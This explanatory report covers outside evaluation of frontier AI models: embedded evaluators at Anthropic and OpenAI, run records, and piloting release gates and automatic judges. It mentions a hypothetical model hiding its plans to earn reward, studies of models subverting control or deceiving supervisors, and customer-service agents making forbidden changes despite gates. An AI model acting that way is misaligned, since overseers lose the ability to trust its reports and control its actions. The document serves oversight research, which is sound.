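Developers have reasonable security concerns about giving outsiders more access. An evaluator could leak a way around a model's safeguards, or misuse a version that refuses nothing. Even the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can help a competitor work out the model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts, non-disclosure agreements, on-site work, and remote access that keeps the model on the developer's servers.

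These protections make deeper access more realistic, but some make a re-run less independent. If the evaluators work on the developer's servers, a fault in those servers can affect both the original run and the re-run. But a new environment for a dangerous cyber test is another place where someone could leave a network connection open. The evaluators could reduce that risk by using the developer's containment and rebuilding only the grader and software themselves, provided that both parties check the containment first.

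### Embedded evaluators since September

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included work with an outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and the companies they assess.

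Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

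Anthropic's arrangement with METR is stronger. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic staff may share almost anything with them except user data, legal matters and details of model architecture. Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* adds that METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask METR to remove information in predefined categories, but METR may tell readers that it removed something. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, need permission to publish.

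OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company promising access to some of its researchers' resources, including unfinished versions of models, source code, and training and evaluation data. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* details how the four agreements are narrower than that list might suggest.

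| Assessor | Subject | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Can't publish what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
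| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's work is the most relevant to gates because it examines the tests themselves. Its first assessment lasts only six weeks. A second, planned for early 2027, would include information about how test results affect release decisions. Until then, Transluce could find that a test is poor without learning how much that test influenced those decisions.

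Apollo's access to training could reveal faults that are difficult to find with a re-run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work at OpenAI for four months and study, among other things, whether training gives models an incentive to subvert control. Someone who can inspect the training might find that a grader rewarded Heron for hiding its plans, while an outsider who saw only Heron's good score would have to guess.

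Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

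The restrictions on conversations matter because employees often know which runs failed or which results the company left out. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more cautious about talking to an assessor.

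Evaluators also depend on developers for access and sometimes for money. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The rules in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. These help with conflicts of interest that money or a future job could create, but a developer can still decline to renew the contract of an evaluator it finds troublesome. Apollo's right to describe its own limits publicly is a useful protection. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, for example, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it weakens the conclusions.

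### Records that allow a later check

Sometimes nobody discovers a fault until months after a test. Suppose Heron's developer learns in June that one of its supplier's test environments had an open network connection in January. The developer needs to know whether Heron's alignment test used that environment. If the supplier kept no record, the developer may have to repeat the whole test, or may never find out.

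A commentary in SC Media proposes that evaluators keep a dated record of each run, which should include:

- the version of the environment or harness
- the network rules that were actually in force
- the systems that the model was supposed to target
- the settings of the model and its safeguards
- whether other customers shared the infrastructure
- where to find the remaining evidence.

The record should include the rules actually in force, because a contract can specify an isolated environment while the real one is open to the internet. For a gate, the developer should also record how it scored the run and which release decision used the result.

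The commentary also proposes two contractual rights for customers. The first would require an evaluator to tell them about any serious fault in infrastructure that their tests used, even if another customer's test revealed it. The second would let them ask the evaluator to check all their past runs for the faulty set-up. Irregular's customers could have used both rights in 2026, after a single faulty scenario affected several of them. An evaluator that expects such requests has a reason to keep good records from the start.

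The same records would help a developer avoid choosing a second evaluator that rents the same test environment as the first.

### Testing a gate before relying on it

Complete records don't guarantee good measurement. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) describes a research project that delivered every request correctly and kept detailed logs, but had to stop because its measuring instrument was too unstable.

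Zhu and Zhang wanted to know whether a language model, their instrument, could judge from part of a solution to an arithmetic problem whether the final answer would be right. They preregistered the study, fixing the method and pass marks before collecting the results, but they disclose that in the second of their two campaigns they fixed part of the method after seeing two development results. The instrument had to pass several gates before the main research could begin. In each campaign, it failed one that ended the work.

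In the first campaign, the model scored four solutions to each problem and later rescored some of them. The rankings from the two rounds had to have a median correlation of at least 0.90, but it was only 0.40, even though the scores typically changed by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. In about 84% of problems, the four solutions were all right or all wrong, so there was little to rank. The smallest gap between two scores was typically less than a billionth, so tiny changes were enough to reorder them.

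More data wouldn't have solved this. In a simulation based on the same scores, Zhu and Zhang averaged up to 500 answers for each measurement, which would have taken 748,000 calls to the model. The instrument failed the gate in all 500 simulated attempts.

In the second campaign, a model ranked ten candidates in each of 100 requests. Zhu and Zhang sent the same requests again a day later. At least 99% of the rankings had to match, but only 78% did. The delay did not cause the mismatches, since later tests found nearly the same median agreement within a day (80.5%) as between days (80.0%). Typical agreement ranged from 74% to 88% across the four providers they tried.

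One likely reason is that providers process many customers' requests together, which can slightly change the calculations. When Zhu and Zhang used a model on a server set up to prevent this, agreement was still below the 99% gate, at 98.7% while the server was quiet and 89.3% while it was busy.

They conclude that no instrument of the kind they audited could have passed either gate. Both gates were for a measuring instrument in an academic study and didn't decide any model's release. But a release gate with an unreachable limit would be just as uninformative, because it would stop safe and unsafe models alike. Staff would probably get used to overriding it.

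#### Pilot, simulate, then fix the limit

Zhu and Zhang recommend three steps. The developer first runs a small pilot to measure how much the results vary and how large a difference it needs to detect. It then simulates the gate many times with a sound instrument and with a faulty one. The sound instrument should pass at least 90% of the time and the faulty one at most 10%. The developer sets the limit only after this check. A pilot of about a thousand calls, roughly 2% of the study's total, would have shown that both gates were unreachable.

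Heron's developer could use this method to check the automatic judge for its alignment test. Staff write transcripts in which a model deceives its supervisor, and count how many the judge flags. Suppose the pilot suggests that a sound judge flags 95% of these transcripts, and the developer would consider a judge faulty if it flagged only 80%. If the judge's mistakes are independent, a judge's chances of passing are as follows.

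| Rule for accepting the judge | Sound judge passes | Faulty judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| Flags all 50 of 50 | 8% | Almost never |
| Flags at least 45 of 50 | 96% | 5% |
| Flags at least 9 of 10 | 91% | 38% |

Only the second rule meets both targets. The first would reject nearly every sound judge, even though it seems the safest. The third accepts too many faulty judges because ten transcripts are too few.

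This check is much easier than certifying the whole battery, which could require hundreds of known unsafe models, but it also proves less. The judge might detect the deception that staff wrote and miss the kinds that Heron has learned. If the developer trains Heron against the judge, it needs new transcripts based on how Heron behaves after that training.

The developer should also choose its measure of agreement between runs before seeing the results. Of Zhu and Zhang's 100 repeated rankings, 78% matched exactly, 95% had the same first choice, and 98.6% of the pairs of candidates stayed in the same order. Someone choosing a measure afterwards could cite the first figure to call the instrument unreliable, or the last to call it almost perfect. The right measure depends on the decision. If the developer only wants to know which of ten checkpoints is best, a swap between the eighth and ninth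 doesn't matter.

If the decision needs the full ranking, the developer can combine several answers into one measurement. In another simulation by Zhu and Zhang, two combined rankings matched 98% of the time with five answers in each, and 99.9% with nine. The rule has to set the number of answers in advance, because otherwise the developer could keep asking until it got the ranking it wanted.

A pilot should cover everything between the test and the decision, including any summary the decision-makers read. Im also tested three gates meant to stop customer-service agents from making forbidden changes. These gates operated while the agents were working, not at model release, and they did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. In the cases Im traced, the gates rejected valid requests because the summary they received omitted the order's status and the fact that the customer had proved their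 identity. Im could find this fault because the study had recorded each gate's decisions and the evidence behind them. A release committee that reads a two-page summary of several weeks of testing could be misled in the same way, even if every test had worked.
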